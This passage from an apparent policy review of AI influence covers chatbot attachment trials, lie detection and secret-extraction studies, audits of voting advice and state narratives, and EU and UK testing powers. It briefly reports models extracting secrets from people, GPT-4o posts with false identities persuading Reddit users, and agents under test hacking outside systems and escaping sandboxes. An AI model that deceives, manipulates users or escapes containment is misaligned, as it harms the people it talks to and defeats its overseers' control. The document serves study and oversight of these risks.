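The researchers recruited people for the daily and single-session studies from the same pool but did not randomly assign them to one or the other, so comparisons between the two studies are weaker evidence than comparisons within them.

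### Enjoyment and attachment

The main results compare the two warm settings with the two cold ones, so they don't show how a warm chatbot differs from an ordinary one. These are the differences in the daily study, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Warm models minus cold models (points) |
|---|---|
| Engaging | 7.4 |
| Likeable | 5.4 |
| Helpful | 0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling connected to the AI and understood by it | 10.3 |
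| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 |
| Reliance on the AI | 2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | 2.5 |
| Seeing the AI as a friend more than a tool | 14.5 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 |
| Impression that AI seems conscious | 11.0 |
| Belief that AI really is conscious | 4.9 |

In the first session, participants rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold models, but by the twentieth the lead was only four points. Ratings of the warm models fell by 0.17 points per session, or about three points over the month, while ratings of the cold models rose by 0.19 points per session. Slightly more than half of the lost lead therefore came from participants finding the cold models more engaging over time.

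Sadness at the end of each week's conversations rose instead, by 1.9 points a week on average and somewhat faster with warmer models. Kirk and colleagues compare this with a pattern from addiction research, in which people keep wanting something they like less and less. They also considered a more innocent explanation, that novelty was wearing off while attachment deepened, as happens in good human relationships. But people in such relationships usually come to feel better understood, and participants' sense of being understood fell by 1.7 points a week, fastest with the warm models.

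The evidence that sadness grew over time is weaker than the evidence that it differed between warm and cold models. Most of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access to the AI for good, which changed what the question meant. Some may also have been sorry to lose a paid daily task. Pay can't explain why people were sadder to leave the warm models, because everyone received the same rate.

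Gausen summarised the result as people seeking more AI companionship while enjoying it less. But the researchers measured whether people said they intended to seek a companion, not whether they later did. The summary also doesn't describe most participants. When Kirk and colleagues looked at each person's trend, liking for the AI and sadness at leaving it rose together in 45% of participants and fell together in 18%. Another 14% liked the AI more but felt less sad to leave it, and only 23% showed the worrying combination of liking it less and feeling sadder to leave it.

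The researchers call this last pattern a signal of dependency. They estimated that one extra person would show it for every 23 who used a warm model instead of a cold one. The figure was one in 11, or about nine percentage points, when they compared people who discussed emotional matters with a warm model to people who discussed policy with a cold one. But the classification depends only on whether each trend went up or down, so someone whose ratings barely changed could count as dependent.

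*Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies. The review concluded that people do form meaningful bonds with robots and chatbots, but that the evidence does not show true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. Kirk and colleagues likewise show only that a model's manner can cause people to miss it more, not that it causes addiction.

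### Why the warmest model was not the most attractive

Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked around λ = 0.5 and were lower at λ = 1. The researchers suggest that a chatbot may put people off if it displays too much emotion or claims too much experience, similar to the "uncanny valley" discomfort people feel when a robot looks almost human. The trial tested only five settings, so the true peak could be somewhat above or below 0.5.

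A regulator therefore can't assume that the most effusive chatbot creates the most attachment. Moderate warmth is close to what companies already offer. When the researchers scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, they found that models were getting warmer and that the typical 2025 model was about as warm as their steered model at λ = 0.28.

Kirk and colleagues suspect that common training methods contribute to this trend. Developers often train models on people's preferences after a single interaction, which is when the warm models had their largest lead. A developer who asked people again after a month would see less reason to make the model warmer. The peak could also move with a more capable model, which might be very warm without seeming false. Llama-3.1-70B was much less capable than the frontier models of its time.

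### Saying goodbye

Ratings of sadness depend on people reporting their feelings accurately, so the researchers added a test of behaviour. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took extra time but didn't change their pay.

In the daily study, 44% said goodbye. The paper reports that their odds of doing so were 2.02 times those of people who had only one session. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the rate in the single-session group follows from

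0.44 / 0.56 = 0.79, and 0.79 / 2.02 = 0.39, so the rate is 0.39 / 1.39 = 28%

Part of the 44% is probably ordinary politeness, since more than a quarter of people said goodbye after one session. Dropouts can't explain the gap between the groups. People who disliked the AI may have left before the month was over, but even if everyone who dropped out would have refused, the daily group's rate would still be just under 40%.

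The goodbyes are much weaker evidence about warmth. People said goodbye most often to moderately warm models, but they also did so often to the coldest one, so the warm and cold settings did not differ significantly on average. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest model, 15.8% felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2.0–3.5% at the other settings. People who said goodbye had also reported far more sadness than those who did not (66 points against 36), which suggests that they were not just being polite.

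The loss can matter more outside a trial. Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that some users of AI companions grieve when an update changes the companion's personality.

### No lasting benefit to wellbeing

Participants felt slightly better, by 2.5 points, immediately after talking to a warm model than after a cold one, but this benefit shrank over the month. The researchers also gave participants standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general wellbeing before and after the four weeks, and combined the answers into one score for emotional health and one for social health.

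Warm models had no detectable effect on either score compared with cold ones. For emotional health, the difference was 0.00 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05, which rules out anything but a tiny effect. If talking to any chatbot helped people equally, this comparison would not show it.

People who discussed emotional matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues then compared both groups with people who had only one session. The policy group was better off than the single-session group, and the emotional group was no worse off. The researchers conclude that emotional conversations may have been more a missed opportunity than a direct harm.

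That conclusion is tentative because it relies on comparing the two studies. The paper also gives the benefit of policy discussions as 0.09 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.25. One of these figures is probably a misprint, since the estimate should lie in the middle of the interval.

The trial also provides little evidence about lonely or unwell people, who might gain or lose most, because its participants were chosen to resemble the British population. A month may also be too short for harm to develop. Participants could press a button to report harm during any conversation, but they used it only for technical problems. That is reassuring about the trial, but researchers don't usually monitor people who use commercial chatbots.

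### Guessing whether someone is lying

A chatbot might gain more influence over someone as they keep talking, for example because the person becomes attached to it or because it learns things about them, including things they would prefer to hide. The UK AI Security Institute's review of its influence research also covers models' ability to infer such information.

These guessing studies used 5,060 conversations in which one player might be lying about a personal fact. Humans judged correctly 53% of the time and the best standard model about 57%. An open model with special training reached up to 74%.

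If the players lied half the time, a coin toss would be right in 50% of cases. A judge who knew the answer in a share k of conversations and tossed a coin in the rest would have an accuracy of k + (1 − k)/2. Solving for k gives k = 2 × accuracy − 1, which is one measure of how far each score is from chance.

| Judge | Accuracy | Equivalent share of answers known (k) |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 53% | 6% |
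| Best standard model | about 57% | 14% |
| Specially trained open model | up to 74% | 48% |

On this measure, people and the best standard model did little better than guessing. The trained model did as well as a judge who knew the answer almost half the time and guessed the rest. With 5,060 independent judgements, the margin of error would be about 1.4 percentage points, so even 53% could be distinguished from chance. With 1,000, it would be about three points, and the human result could be luck.

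The 74% figure is the best result, not the typical one. A model trained for this game may have learned how people lie in it, which could differ from how they lie to an employer or a partner. Still, the gap between 57% and 74% matters for testing because anyone can train an open model further. A test of standard models would have missed most of the ability that a determined user could obtain. The same was true of AISI's persuasion training.

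Other research has been less favourable to AI. Neuroscience News' *AI Can Spot Lies, But Not as Well as Humans Can* describes experiments in which models judged from audio or video recordings whether people were lying. In one, the AI correctly identified 85.8% of lies but was much less accurate when people told the truth. A model that labels most statements as lies will catch most lies, so the 85.8% figure doesn't show that the AI can tell lies from the truth.

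Even 74% accuracy would be too low for many practical uses. Suppose a model is equally accurate with liars and honest people, and an employer uses it to question 1,000 staff, 50 of whom are lying. The model would flag 37 liars and 247 honest people, so only 13% of those flagged would be lying. A fraudster might still find the same model useful, because he usually loses nothing by guessing wrong about a stranger.

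### Getting people to give secrets away

In an earlier series of AISI experiments, which Gausen described in the 2025 talk, 16,000 people played deception games in which a conversational partner tried to get them to reveal secret information. Participants earned a reward for keeping it secret if their partner was an AI. Gausen called the models "superhuman" at extracting the information, meaning they did better than human players, but gave no success rates, so the size of their advantage is unclear.

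The models may have won because they were good at drawing information out of people, or because they passed as human and participants would then have seen less reason to be careful. Gausen's figures don't separate these two explanations. Labelling the chatbot as AI would be a useful safeguard if the models won by passing as human, but perhaps not if they were good at drawing out information.

The secrets were also part of a game, and someone who gave one away to a stranger lost only a small reward. People might guard a password or a medical diagnosis more carefully. But they may not need much encouragement to confide in an AI. In the month-long trial, participants rated their comfort in sharing personal thoughts with the AI at 68 out of 100 on average, well above their ratings on the other measures of attachment. The warm models raised this rating by only 2.5 points, so people were fairly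 willing to confide even in a cold one.

### Whether attachment and knowledge make other influence stronger

AISI infers that users' attachment to a model, and the information it has about them, would strengthen its other forms of influence. This is plausible because people take advice from friends that they would ignore from a stranger, and someone who talks to a chatbot every day gives it more chances to persuade them. Personal information would help too, as when a fraudster who knows that someone is in debt tailors an offer to them.

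There is little direct evidence on attachment. The warm models increased participants' self-reported reliance, which includes acting on the AI's advice, by only 2.7 points. The eight-week field experiment by Velez and colleagues found that a familiar chatbot had almost no effect when it slipped political arguments into everyday conversations. This gives reason to doubt that familiarity is enough, though the chatbot wasn't designed to form a bond with its users. In the spoken trial on feminism, flattery was also not associated with larger changes of opinion.

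Kirk and colleagues collected data that could help settle the question. Each week, participants in the trial also discussed whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity, whether to continue with the study, and a moral dilemma. Those assigned to policy debates rated their support for a policy before and after the AI argued for it. The researchers have reserved the results on influence for a separate paper. If the warm models prove more persuasive and their lead grows over the four weeks, AISI's inference will be much stronger. Even then, sycophancy could explain the result, because the warm models were also more likely to agree with people.

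Researchers have done more to test the effects of giving models information about the user, and the results mostly count against the inference. Personal information added very little in AISI's experiments on political persuasion. In the month-long trial, memory of earlier conversations had little effect on attachment and none on wellbeing, although participants clearly noticed it. They also rated warm models without memory 13 points more personalised than cold ones. The feeling of being known apparently depends partly on the model's manner, not only on the information it has about the user. Faisal suggests that limiting how far AI systems can personalise messages might reduce their persuasive advantage, but on this evidence such limits would achieve little in political debates.

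These tests covered fairly ordinary knowledge about a person, such as their age, political party, opinions and earlier conversations. A secret could be more useful for influencing someone, because it can reveal what they fear or would pay to hide. The guessing and extraction studies suggest that models can sometimes obtain secrets, but they didn't test whether knowing them helps a model influence what people do.

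A direct test of attachment would randomly assign people to use a warm or a cold model for a month. Everyone would then get the same request, half from their usual chatbot and half from an unfamiliar one. If the usual chatbot's advantage over the unfamiliar one was larger among people who had used the warm model, the relationship itself would probably be adding to its influence. If the advantage was the same in both groups, familiarity would be the better explanation.

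## Evidence from chatbots in public use

In nearly all the experiments on beliefs, actions and attachment, researchers arranged the conversations themselves. Public bodies have also studied the chatbots that people already use, by checking the chatbots' answers and asking people what they use them for.

### The Dutch test of voting advice

In October 2025, eight days before a general election, the Dutch data protection authority warned voters not to ask chatbots which party to vote for. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025) describes the test behind the warning. The authority compared four well-known chatbots with two online voting aids, StemWijzer and Kieskompas, which ask people for their views on a list of issues and calculate which parties are closest. The chatbots included ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, according to DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy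 watchdog warns* (2025). The testers gave the chatbots various questions and instructions, some of which exactly matched one party's positions, and recorded which party came first.

Chatbots put either the Dutch right-wing party PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first more than 56% of the time, whatever the user had asked. One chatbot did so more than 80% of the time. D66, SP, VVD and PvdD came first much less often, and BBB, CDA, SGP and DENK almost never did, Security Management reported.

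Whether 56% is too high depends on the users' mix of views. Polls gave the two parties just over a third of the vote combined, according to torre.news' *Dutch regulator issues AI election advice warning*, so even a chatbot that recommended parties in proportion to their support would have named them less often. If the test's imaginary voters were spread evenly over the 15 parties in parliament, a perfect adviser would have put one of the two first 13% of the time (2/15). The clearest sign of a fault, which doesn't depend on a baseline, is that the chatbots almost never mentioned some parties, including the CDA, even when the user's views matched that party's exactly.

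A likely reason is that chatbots learn from text in which some parties appear far more often than others. The University of Amsterdam (2025) notes that chatbots' answers draw on unverifiable material from across the internet, including social media and old news, whereas voting aids are built specifically to help people decide how to vote.

The audit shows that the advice was bad, but doesn't show whether anyone followed it. In AlgoSoc's *1 in 10 Dutch citizens are likely to ask AI* (2025), a survey of more than 1,000 Dutch people, 10% thought they were likely to ask an AI tool for election advice, 13% said maybe and 77% said it was unlikely. AlgoSoc extrapolates the 10% to about 1.8 million people, but that is a tenth of the whole population, including children, so the number of voters likely to ask must be smaller.

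Suppose 10% of voters ask a chatbot, half of them are told to vote for a party that doesn't suit them, and one in ten of those follows the advice. The advice would change 0.5% of votes (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1), or less than one of the parliament's 150 seats. If three in ten followed it, it would change about two seats. The survey gives a rough idea of how many voters ask a chatbot, and the audit of how often the advice is wrong, but neither measures how many people follow it. That share could be fairly high among people who decide late, because many voters consult a voting aid only in the last few days, when they have little time to check what it recommends.

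The authority also wanted chatbots to refuse requests for voting advice, according to Euronews (2025). A minister later told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that the audit was one reason for talks with chatbot companies about protecting elections.

### Whether Chinese models repeat state narratives

In September 2025, CAISI published tests of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. That test used 190 questions about Chinese history and politics, in English and Chinese, according to iHLS's *Study Flags Security Gaps and CCP Alignment in Chinese DeepSeek AI Models*.

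The ratio alone doesn't show how common these narratives were. Four times as many could mean 4% against 1%, or 80% against 20%.

CAISI's next test, of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, is easier to interpret because it gives the level of agreement with Chinese Communist Party (CCP) talking points. Each question has a list of these, and the "CCP alignment score" is the share that the model's answers agree with, averaged across questions. A model that agreed with two of five talking points on one question and none of five on another would score 20%. Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 26% in Chinese, similar to DeepSeek's R1-0528, but only 7% in English, and its scores in Spanish and Arabic were very low. CAISI had added questions since its DeepSeek report, so scores from the two reports can't be compared.

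An English speaker would therefore have seen far less of this slant than a Chinese speaker using the same model. The average also doesn't show how the slant is spread across subjects. A model could score 26% by repeating a quarter of the party line on every subject, or by repeating nearly all of it on a few subjects and none on the rest. The second pattern would be more misleading to anyone who asked about those few subjects.

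There has been little follow-up in 2026. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on hacking, software, science, reasoning and mathematics, and reported no narrative score. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers capabilities, security and safeguards but has no section on state narratives, although foreign influence is still part of the centre's remit.

CAISI also tests only for slant toward the narratives of one foreign government. It does so under a presidential plan that directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and the commerce secretary introduced the DeepSeek results as proof that "American AI dominates". The measurements may still be accurate, but a model that scores zero isn't necessarily neutral, because the test would not detect an American slant.

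In *Guided Intelligence*, a broader study funded by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, Colville, Yang and colleagues examined models from ten companies, some Chinese and some built on Chinese models. They found none completely free of what the Chinese Communist Party calls guidance of public opinion. They distinguish guidance, which selects what the user gets to read, from censorship, which only withholds information. Guidance persisted in versions of DeepSeek's model that outside developers had altered to stop it refusing questions. Some Qwen models gave guided answers that appeared only in English, which testers who expect the worst results in Chinese could easily miss. The study is qualitative, so it does not measure how often guidance occurs.

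Guidance can also appear in answers about other countries, where a test limited to questions about Chinese history would miss it. CEPA describes an Estonian report in which researchers asked DeepSeek about atrocities in the Ukrainian town of Bucha. The model vaguely acknowledged international concern and added, unasked, that "China has consistently supported peace and dialogue".

These tests matter more if the slant carries over into products that don't mention China. Models from the Qwen family were the base for 39% of the fine-tuned models on the sharing site Hugging Face in the first half of 2025, according to Colville and colleagues, and the licences often let a company use a model without disclosing which one. They found that developers struggled to remove the guidance. But it doesn't always survive distillation, which means training a new model on an older one's answers. *Censorship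 in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a DeepSeek model that claimed there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps in China, and a model distilled from it that said the evidence showed they existed. An auditor should therefore test the finished product and not infer its slant from its origins.

As in the Dutch case, the evidence does not show whether the answers affected people's decisions. CAISI chose questions likely to draw slanted answers, and most users may never ask one. CAISI also reports that downloads of DeepSeek models rose nearly 1,000% from January 2025, but that Kimi K2 Thinking had only a tenth as many downloads a month after its release as DeepSeek R1 had at the same age. Downloads are a poor guide to how many people read a model's answers, because a single download can serve a million users or go unused.

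### British voters who asked chatbots about politics

AISI has come closer than either of these audits to measuring an effect on voters. It surveyed nearly 2,500 of them about the British general election of 2024 and ran two randomised controlled trials. UK AISI described the work in September 2025 in a post called *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*

In the week before the vote, 32% of chatbot users had used one to research election topics. The AI Security Institute estimates that this was 13% of eligible voters, which implies that about 41% of eligible voters used chatbots (0.13 / 0.32). The margin of error on the 13% would be about 1.3 percentage points for a simple random sample of 2,500. People misremembering what they looked up and when is probably a larger source of error.

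The experiment compared people who researched political issues with a chatbot to people who searched the internet. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, by almost the same amount. This is the right comparison because most people who ask a chatbot about a party's tax policy would otherwise have searched for it. The comparison will be harder to repeat now that search engines put AI-written answers at the top of their results.

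In AISI's persuasion experiments, by contrast, the most persuasive conversations contained many false claims, but the researchers had told the model to persuade. Here people were simply looking things up. Together, the two results suggest that the instructions given to a chatbot matter a great deal, which is a problem for voters because they can't see them.

The result doesn't contradict the Dutch audit either, because a chatbot may describe every party's policies correctly and still match a voter with the wrong party. AISI measured what people knew, not how they voted. It also warns that other studies have found larger effects on belief in misinformation.

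### Emotional use

The AI Security Institute also asked 2,028 people in the UK whether they used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction. It found that 33% had done so in the past year, 8% did so every week and 4% every day. The sample matched the census, but these were probably the same people as the main group in the institute's month-long trial of warm and cold chatbots, which was exactly the same size. People who sign up to talk to an AI every weekday for a month may be keener on AI than the average person of the same age and sex, which would make the figures somewhat too high.

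AISI's researchers looked for signs of dependence in a Reddit forum for users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters. The forum has about 2.5 million members. During one outage, posting rose to more than 30 times the average of about 33 posts an hour. Many people described anxiety, restlessness or lost sleep, and some asked other users for support.

An outage is a useful natural experiment because it takes the chatbot away from everyone at once, including people who would never have volunteered to give it up. If the surge was near 30 times 33, or about 1,000 posts an hour, at most one member in 2,500 was posting in any one hour. Those who posted were presumably the most upset, and users of any popular service complain when it breaks. The posts show that some people experience what they describe as withdrawal, but not how many of the 4% who use AI for emotional purposes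 every day would feel the same.

### Agents that can move money

Some people now let an AI system act for them instead of asking it for advice on a decision. To track this, the AI Security Institute examined MCP servers, software that connects AI agents to outside tools such as a payment service. It identified more than 1,000 finance-related servers from 27,899 public listings. An AI model then sorted these into five levels of autonomy, and people reviewed its work. At the lower levels, an agent can read and analyse data, and at the top two it can carry out transactions, such as trades or transfers of cryptocurrency.

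Between December 2024 and July 2025, servers in the top two levels made up a growing share of new releases and came to dominate them. The share rose most sharply in the last month.

The listings show what developers were offering, but not how people used it. AISI didn't check whether the servers worked as described, and the listings don't record how much money went through them or whether a person approved each payment. They also leave out banks' private systems. Still, they are an early measure of delegated purchasing, which the persuasion experiments don't cover. When a person has delegated a purchase to an agent, anyone who wants to influence the purchase has to influence the agent instead of the person.

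### Why persuasion in trials may not reach elections

In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Tadepalli, Simon and Linch (2026) all doubt that the effects measured in the lab have carried over to politics. If chatbots can move opinions by ten points or more in a single conversation, one might expect to see the results by now.

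Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and thinks getting someone's attention is much harder. Researchers paid for that attention in the trials. Campaigns would have to pay for it too, which largely cancels the advantage of having AI write arguments for almost nothing. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuasion by language model costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. With $1 million, a campaign could therefore persuade about 13,000 to 21,000 people using AI instead of 10,000 by traditional methods, a worthwhile gain but not one that would transform politics.

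People also avoid messages they don't want. A voter can close a chat window faster than they can send a canvasser away. Even among the paid users in the field experiment by Velez and colleagues, many never discussed the subject the chatbot was supposed to raise.

Each side in an election can use the same models, whereas in a trial only one side speaks. If two parties reach equally many voters with equally persuasive chatbots, their effects on the result roughly cancel out, even though many individuals may have changed their minds. Simon also considers views that people already hold even harder to shift. Linch cites some evidence against this, a 2024 study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, with the reduction still present two months later.

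Overall, Linch guesses that AI is between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional at persuasion, broadly defined to include building relationships and shaping what a whole society takes for granted. He gives more weight to his impression of the outside world than to the experiments. That is reasonable, but an impression that little AI persuasion is happening is weak evidence if such persuasion would be hard to notice.

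The chances of detecting chatbots' influence on an election are poor. If 13% of voters researched an election with a chatbot, as in Britain in 2024, and slanted answers changed the vote of one in 50 of them, about 0.26% of votes would change. That could decide a close constituency, but an opinion poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points, so such a poll would not detect the change. Nobody could confirm it from the election result either, because there is no second election without chatbots to compare it with.

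The British figures are from 2024, when models were weaker and fewer people used them, so the lack of visible effects in past elections is limited evidence about future ones.

Some people already use AI to deceive or influence others outside the laboratory. State-linked groups, for example, have used it to seek IT jobs under false identities. By mid-2024, eleven major Chinese media outlets had set up studios for AI-generated content or were collaborating on such content and on language models, according to Colville and colleagues. These cases don't show that the content changes many minds.

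The most direct evidence of persuasion in a natural setting comes from an unethical experiment by researchers in Zurich. They secretly ran accounts with posts written by GPT-4o on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Linch reports that the accounts changed people's minds more often than about 98% of real users. In OpenAI's own test, where paid raters judged arguments of the same kind, GPT-4o had reached only about the 78th percentile. The accounts also used false identities, including those of a rape victim and a trauma counsellor.

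Part of the sceptics' case doesn't apply to this experiment, because nobody had paid these users or told them that an AI was involved. The objection about attention still applies, because people go to that forum to be argued with. The experiment also can't separate the effect of good arguments from that of false life stories, which researchers at AISI and DeepMind would not be allowed to use.

The sceptical argument is weaker for voting advice than for campaigns that have to seek out voters. People bring their questions to chatbots like those in the Dutch audit, usually with no opponent in the conversation, and few would see the answer as an unwanted message. If AI does change an election, it may well be through advice that people asked for, and that advice could be slanted without anyone intending it.

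### Which data would decide the matter

Most of the useful records belong to companies and campaigns, so governments would have to ask for them or, where the law allows, demand them.

| Data | Who holds them | What they could show | What they would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation logs | Chatbot developers | How often people ask for political advice, and how slanted the replies are | How the users then voted |
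| Comparisons of two versions of a chatbot, given to users at random | Chatbot developers | Whether a change in the answers changes what users say and do later | Anything users do away from the chatbot |
| Contact records | Parties and campaign firms | How many people agree to talk to a campaign's chatbot, and what each conversation costs | Failures, if campaigns share only their successes |
| Records of fake accounts | Social media platforms | How many people saw and answered AI-written posts | Accounts that nobody has detected |

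A field trial that invited randomly chosen voters to talk to a campaign's chatbot would be more informative than any of these. Researchers could then use official records to see who voted, but they would need a survey to find out whom people voted for.

Such a trial would have to be very large, because most people would ignore the invitation. When about half of voters support each side, the margin of error for a difference between two groups of n people is

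1.96 × √(0.25/n + 0.25/n)

If everyone invited had the conversation and it moved support by ten percentage points, a study would need fewer than 200 people in each group to get a margin of error as small as the effect. If only one in ten accepted, the average effect on those invited would be one point, and a margin of error that small would require about 19,000 people in each group. Detecting the effect reliably would take roughly twice as many people in either case. A government institute that tried to sway that many voters in a real election would also face obvious objections, even if it argued equally for both sides.

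A trial of voting advice would be easier to defend. Researchers could recruit people who already plan to ask a chatbot how to vote, then give half of them its usual answer and the other half the same answer plus the result from a voting aid. No participant would get worse advice than they would have got without the trial. Asking both groups afterwards which party they chose would show what share of people follow a chatbot's bad advice, a figure the Dutch audit lacks.

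## Legal powers, access to models and the use made of results

A government can test a model before its release only if the developer provides access, and the response to a bad result depends on who has the power to act. The European Union has written into law the powers to obtain access and to act on results. Britain and the United States rely on agreements with developers, while China requires companies to assess their own human-like chatbots and report to a regulator.

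### The EU's ban on manipulative techniques

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has banned certain manipulative practices since 2 February 2025. Under Article 5, a practice is illegal only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. The AI system uses subliminal techniques, or techniques that are purposefully manipulative or deceptive.
2. The aim or effect is to distort someone's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
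3. The person takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. That decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

A related ban covers systems that exploit someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation. It applies only when this distorts the person's behaviour and causes significant harm, but deception isn't required.

No single test in this field could prove a breach. Counting manipulative cues in transcripts provides evidence about the first condition, and a randomised trial can show that the chatbot changed people's decisions. Evidence for the fourth condition has to come from real cases, because researchers can't ethically cause significant harm.

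The word "purposefully" is also awkward, because it is hard to establish what a model intends.

The ban applies to agents as well as chatbots. The European Commission advises that compliance may require developers to build safeguards into an agent's design. The ban also covers systems that were on the market before it took effect.

Enforcement may be the weakest part. National authorities do much of it, and Kai Zenner, a European Parliament adviser who helped draft the EU AI Act, warned that most member states are "almost broke" and are losing experts to technology companies, according to Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The Commission has proposed giving the AI Office oversight of systems built on general-purpose models, which would centralize more of this work.

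### What developers promise under the code

Separate rules cover the models underneath these systems. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and the European Commission can designate others. According to the Commission, a model's level of autonomy or tool use can be decisive in that choice. The Act's criteria for designation don't include the ability to persuade.

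Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, and the EU's code of practice describes one way to do it. A company can decline to sign the code, but it must show by other means that it complies with the AI Act. The code names four risks that every signatory must examine: loss of control, harmful manipulation, hacking, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

As *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, signatories work out how each risk could lead to harm, test the model and estimate how likely and severe the harm would be. They then compare the result with measurable risk tiers, at least one of which their models have not yet reached. They may continue developing or releasing the model only if the risk is acceptable. Otherwise they must add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it, and then assess it again.

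The code also requires a safety margin, partly because testers may fail to bring out a model's full ability, a known weakness of task tests. For example, if a company sets its limit at 60% on a self-replication test and believes that better tools could add ten percentage points, it should act when the model scores 50%.

But the company chooses the tiers and decides what counts as acceptable. The code requires it to justify these choices and to send its unredacted safety framework to the AI Office within five business days of completing it. A company could follow this procedure and still set a limit that most people would consider too high. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, found that large technology companies had privileged access to the drafting of the code and heavily influenced its weakening. According to the Future of Life Institute, the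 Commission maintains that all participants had equal opportunities.

The code's provisions for outside testers are stronger. Signatories must give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with minimal safeguards, unless those evaluators already have access to an equally safe model. Companies may not take legal or technical action against evaluators who test in good faith and handle their findings responsibly, and must normally let them publish within 30 business days. British testers have no such guarantee, and AISI had to test GPT-5 for sabotage without seeing its reasoning.

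### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The duties on developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to demand information and access to a model. Under Article 92 of the Act, the Commission can evaluate a model itself if a company's documents don't settle whether the company is complying, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can hire independent experts for this and ask for access through the developer's interface or to the source code.

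If the evaluation reveals a risk, the Commission can require the company to reduce it, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. This later deadline applies to many of the models in the published persuasion trials, such as GPT-4o.

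In 2025 the European Commission announced a €9.08 million tender for outside contractors to help it evaluate AI models, according to the Future of Life Institute. Separate lots cover loss of control, harmful manipulation, hacking, weapons and "sociotechnical" risks. For each risk, contractors hold workshops on how harm might arise, build tests, write a standard assessment procedure and monitor the risk over time. A sixth lot pays for software to test agents on many benchmarks.

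If the lots were equal, each would be worth about €1.5 million. That is small compared with AISI's budget, but it could pay for large trials. Paying 77,000 participants £3 each, for example, would cost about £230,000. The budget for the manipulation lot would therefore allow tests with real people as well as simulated users.

The first major use of the new powers may concern loss of control. On 4 December 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, after agents under test had hacked outside systems. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the tests.

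The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. But the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, which poorly fits an agent that was supposed to stay in a sandbox. A company that planned a careful trial outside the laboratory could therefore face stricter rules than one whose agent got out by accident. If the lawyers are right, the law has a gap for accidental escapes, which have provided the most serious evidence about autonomous agents.

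### Britain's access by agreement

Britain has no general law on frontier AI, so AISI needs developers' consent to test their models. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, companies agreed to testing before release, but in 2024 a parliamentary committee raised concerns about reports that the institute had been unable to get access to some models, according to Computer Weekly. By May 2026 the government was telling Parliament that AISI had worked with all the frontier companies before they released their models, according to Westminster Brief.

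The arrangement broke down briefly four months later. According to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI got its access back after 17 days. A delay of that length could use up most of the time testers have before a release, though it hardly matters for studying trends over years.

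AISI shares its results with the public, developers and ministers, but how to act on them is a political or commercial decision. For example, AISI could publish its finding about GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks and advise OpenAI, but it had no power to delay the model's release.

The institute's advice can still influence the government. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, had AISI publish its November letter on automated AI research and the same day announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Budget had provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defence and the protection of public services. Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered AISI's help with independent evaluations, which each company is free to refuse.

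### Whether AISI should have legal powers

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, makes the fullest case for changing the current voluntary arrangements. The MPs point out that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither early access to models nor disclosure of incidents. The arrangements also leave open what happens when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

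The committee identified ten gaps in British law, and most of them concern testing. Britain has no legal right of access to models, no independent check on companies' safety claims and no duty to report incidents. Companies don't have to provide evidence of safety before a release, and nobody can halt one. The law also places too few controls on how companies use a model internally before releasing it. This last gap matters especially for autonomy, because a model may help to build its successor before any outsider tests it.

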